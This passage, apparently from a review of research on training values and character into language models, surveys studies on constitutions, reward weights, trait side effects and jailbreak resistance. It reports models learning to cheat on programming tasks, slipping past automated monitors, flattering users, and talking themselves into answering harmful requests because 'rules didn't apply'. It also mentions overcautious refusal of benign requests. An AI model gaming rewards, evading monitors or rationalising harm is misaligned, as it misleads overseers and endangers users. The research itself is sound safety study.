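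Models that saw the comments from the beginning followed the constitution best. They also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other models favoured learning and creativity. The models were then tested on moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. Models that saw the comments from the beginning chose the risky option less often than the others. Adding the comments late did not improve choices in these dilemmas, but it was enough to make a model resist jailbreaks.

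The advantage of early over late comments on the dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 in the larger model. Minder and colleagues see this as a sign that the method improves with scale. The result is encouraging, but two models are weak evidence of a trend, and they differed in both size and amount of training data.

This is good evidence that values can generalize to situations the training didn't cover, but it has two limits. First, each dilemma offers two options, and the team recorded which one the model gave a higher probability, so the model didn't have to identify a moral problem or come up with a response. Second, the benefits shrank when the post-training conversations kept their original answers instead of using answers in the new persona, so values from pretraining evidently still depend on post-training.

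The method also requires pretraining a model from scratch, because the comments have to be in the pretraining data. That is harder for a university group than fine-tuning a company's open model, which can take an afternoon. Ai2's open data made the experiment easier, and Minder and colleagues have released their own models and data for others to build on.

### A constitution as adjustable weights

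A constitution usually lists principles without specifying how much each should count. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) quantified Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The researchers, at New York University, Harvard and Stanford, had Claude Opus 4.7 break it into 329 criteria, then revised them over several passes. One criterion covers overstating certainty, and others cover feedback that is too harsh or too soft. The experiments used the 89 criteria that varied enough to matter or that the researchers wanted to adjust.

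An LLM judge scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w_1 · s_1(x, y) + w_2 · s_2(x, y) + … + w_89 · s_89(x, y)

where s_k is the score of answer y to prompt x on criterion k, and w_k is the weight of that criterion. To set the initial weights, the researchers had the model they were about to train rank sample answers with guidance from the constitution, and fitted the weights to those rankings. They could then change any weight by hand.

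For their political experiment, the researchers added a number β to the weight on conservative arguments and subtracted it from the weight on liberal ones. Suppose a question about rent control has two candidate answers. Answer A scores 1 for liberal argument and 0 for conservative argument, and its total reward is 5.0. Answer B has the opposite political scores and a total reward of 4.8. With β = 0.3, A drops to 4.7 and B rises to 5.1, so B now has the higher reward. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, without reinforcement learning.

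They did this with three open models of 12 to 20 billion parameters, from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. Raising β made the answers of all three more conservative, including on topics absent from the training data. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful. The two adjustments had little effect on each other.

The method also revealed that the fitted weights rewarded flattery. Human and AI judges often prefer answers that agree with the user. A judge can't detect flattery from one answer, because the model might have given the same answer without seeing the user's opinion. The researchers therefore had the model answer the question again without that opinion, and the judge checked whether the substance changed. After they penalised such changes, the trained models responded much less to users' opinions, again even on topics not used in this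 training.

Of all these projects, this one comes closest to solving the problem with UltraFeedback's criteria, which reward an answer without showing whether it would hurt someone. Anyone can read and dispute the weights, but someone still has to choose them, as Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge. The scores also depend on how good the judge is. The experiments test fairly visible behaviours, and a model can argue a conservative position on an unfamiliar topic without holding any value consistently.

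### Side effects on other traits

Training for one trait can also change others. *Side Effects of Character Training*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, measures this in the eleven Qwen models that Maiya and colleagues released. It tests each model against all eleven constitutions, which gives 121 scores.

They used a method called EigenBench. Two models answer a moral dilemma, and another model judges which answer fits a given constitution better, without knowing who wrote it. After many comparisons, EigenBench works out how much each model trusts every other model's answers, and gives more weight to judges that other models trust. A model's final score is

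Elo_j = 1500 + 400 · log10(N · t_j)

where N is the number of models and t_j is model j's share of the total trust. A model with an average share scores 1500, and a gain of 156 points means its share has grown about two and a half times. *EigenBench* (2025) had already tried the measure on Maiya and colleagues' loving version of Llama, and its results supported both the measure and the training.

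Training on a constitution raised a model's score on that constitution by 156 points on average. The gains ranged from 241 for sycophancy to 15 for goodness, the constitution behind the flourishing persona. Every other kind of training lowered the goodness score, including training to be loving. Qwen's goodness score probably started high because Alibaba had already trained the model to be helpful and harmless, which would explain both the small gain and the drops.

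The model trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. This didn't happen when the researchers instead put the sarcasm constitution in the original model's instructions, and the judges then saw the sarcasm as an obvious performance. A developer who trained an assistant to be wittier and tested only its wit would have missed the problem.

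Good characters also held more firmly than bad ones. The researchers tested the loving, sarcastic and misaligned models with instructions to adopt each of the three characters. Training explained 95% of the variation in scores on the loving constitution, and the instructions explained 5%. On the misalignment constitution, the instructions explained 57%, and telling the misaligned model to be loving undid most of its misbehaviour. This is reassuring, although it may be due more to Alibaba's earlier training than to the researchers' own.

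The study covers only one base model, and its dilemmas about AI risk are poorly suited to testing whether a model is poetic. The judges included the character-trained models themselves as well as Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, and a misaligned model's judgments may be unreliable.

Researchers have also checked whether the same personas protect a model from later corruption. *Context Awareness*, a forum post, reports fine-tuning models with these personas on data known to cause broad misbehaviour. On Qwen, all eleven personas, including those with no obvious moral content, reduced the rate of seriously misaligned answers. Most also helped on Llama, but the sarcastic one made the damage far worse. Because its effect reversed between two models of similar size, results from either model may not generalize.

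### Rewarding misbehaviour after character training

Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning after training a model's values, and a badly designed reward can favour behaviour opposed to those values. *It's Just a Small Weapon* tests what happens when it does. Its three researchers, from MATS and Anthropic, used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI.

Their constitution had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. The last two are there because they are easy to measure and the original model didn't already follow them. Training had three steps:

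1. Claude wrote documents describing the rules in various settings, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them.
2. Claude wrote questions to which a rule applied. The model answered them with the constitution in view, and the researchers trained it to give the best of those answers without seeing the constitution.
3. The model went through 60 steps of reinforcement learning, with Claude scoring how well its answers followed the constitution.

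The model then almost always chose the right cheese and the American company. It also cheated less on written tasks with an obvious loophole, such as a thank-you note graded by how often it expresses gratitude. Its honesty on factual questions improved at first but fell almost back to its original level after the third step.

In one experiment, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of new requests in this form before this training and to 82% after 60 steps. The character-trained models reached 60% after 60 steps and had almost caught up with the original after 120. When the researchers also kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on other prompts, the figure after 120 steps was 65%. Character training therefore delayed the damage but didn't prevent it.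 A model trained without the rule against harm resisted about as well, so that rule didn't cause the delay.

The character-trained models seem to have retained their rules but found reasons not to follow them. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification. These excuses show that a model can learn a value and still not act on it, and they are a useful warning sign for anyone monitoring a model's reasoning.

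The other experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks. On one set of new tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models learned to cheat too, even when questions about the constitution made up a quarter of their training. On another set of tasks, automated monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's.

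Some of the character survived outside the behaviour the rewards favoured. After learning to cheat at programming, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on the written tasks. After learning to answer harmful requests, they lied barely more than before, while the original model lied more. The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted, but the preference for America often faded.

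The researchers also compared a bare list of rules with versions that gave reasons for the rules, and found little difference. One version derived a rule against harm from American interests, which is not much of a moral explanation. Li and colleagues had found that explaining the values behind a set of rules made models less likely to twist the rules. The two teams used different tests and different explanations, so the question is still open.

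The experiments were deliberately harsh. Half the prompts in the first invited the misbehaviour, and every programming task in the second allowed cheating. They tested only one model, with one character-training run for each version of the constitution. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reviews earlier work that is consistent with a simple pattern. Trained values lasted fairly well when later reinforcement learning didn't reward the opposite, but a small share of conflicting examples in later fine-tuning could erase them. Ordinary capability training also weakened some effects.

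### Tools, judges and moral judgement

The main experiments compare as follows:

| Work | Training method | Models that wrote data or judged | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennant and colleagues | PPO | None | Moves in games |
| Del Pinal and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning, partly on Alpaca data | Hermes 3, Claude | Refusals and agreement with statements |
| Minder and colleagues | Pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning | Qwen | Multiple-choice questions and jailbreaks |
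| Gaebler and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning on the best-scoring answers | Claude, GPT, the trained models themselves | Political slant, helpfulness, harm and flattery |
| *Side Effects of Character Training* | DPO and supervised fine-tuning, by Maiya and colleagues | GLM, Claude, GPT, Gemini, the trained models themselves | Answers to dilemmas |
| *It's Just a Small Weapon* | Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO | Claude | Harmful answers, cheating, lying and preferences |

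The projects trained for values with general post-training methods and needed no new algorithm. University groups used Alpaca's data, DPO and Ai2's collections with little modification. On technique, this supports the third premise, that skill at training for helpfulness carries over to values. Five of the six projects also needed company models, or models built on them, to write examples or grade answers. An Anthropic researcher supervised *It's Just a Small Weapon*, so that paper is weak evidence of what academics can do alone.

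None of the six studies really tested moral judgement. Several checked only whether a model's answers agree with the text it was trained on. This is even narrower than checking whether they match human verdicts, a test that Snoswell and colleagues had found inadequate. Minder and colleagues went further by using dilemmas that the training never targeted. The game in which the best move for everyone was to defect also went further, and the utilitarian model failed at it.

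A better test would change the facts and see whether the model's answer changes for the right reason. Suppose Priya has already found and corrected the wrong figures, and has asked the user to stop her from checking them again because she is nervous and needs to sleep. A short, friendly message would now be kind, and a model with some judgement would write it. A model that has only learned to refuse requests that sound deceptive would still refuse.
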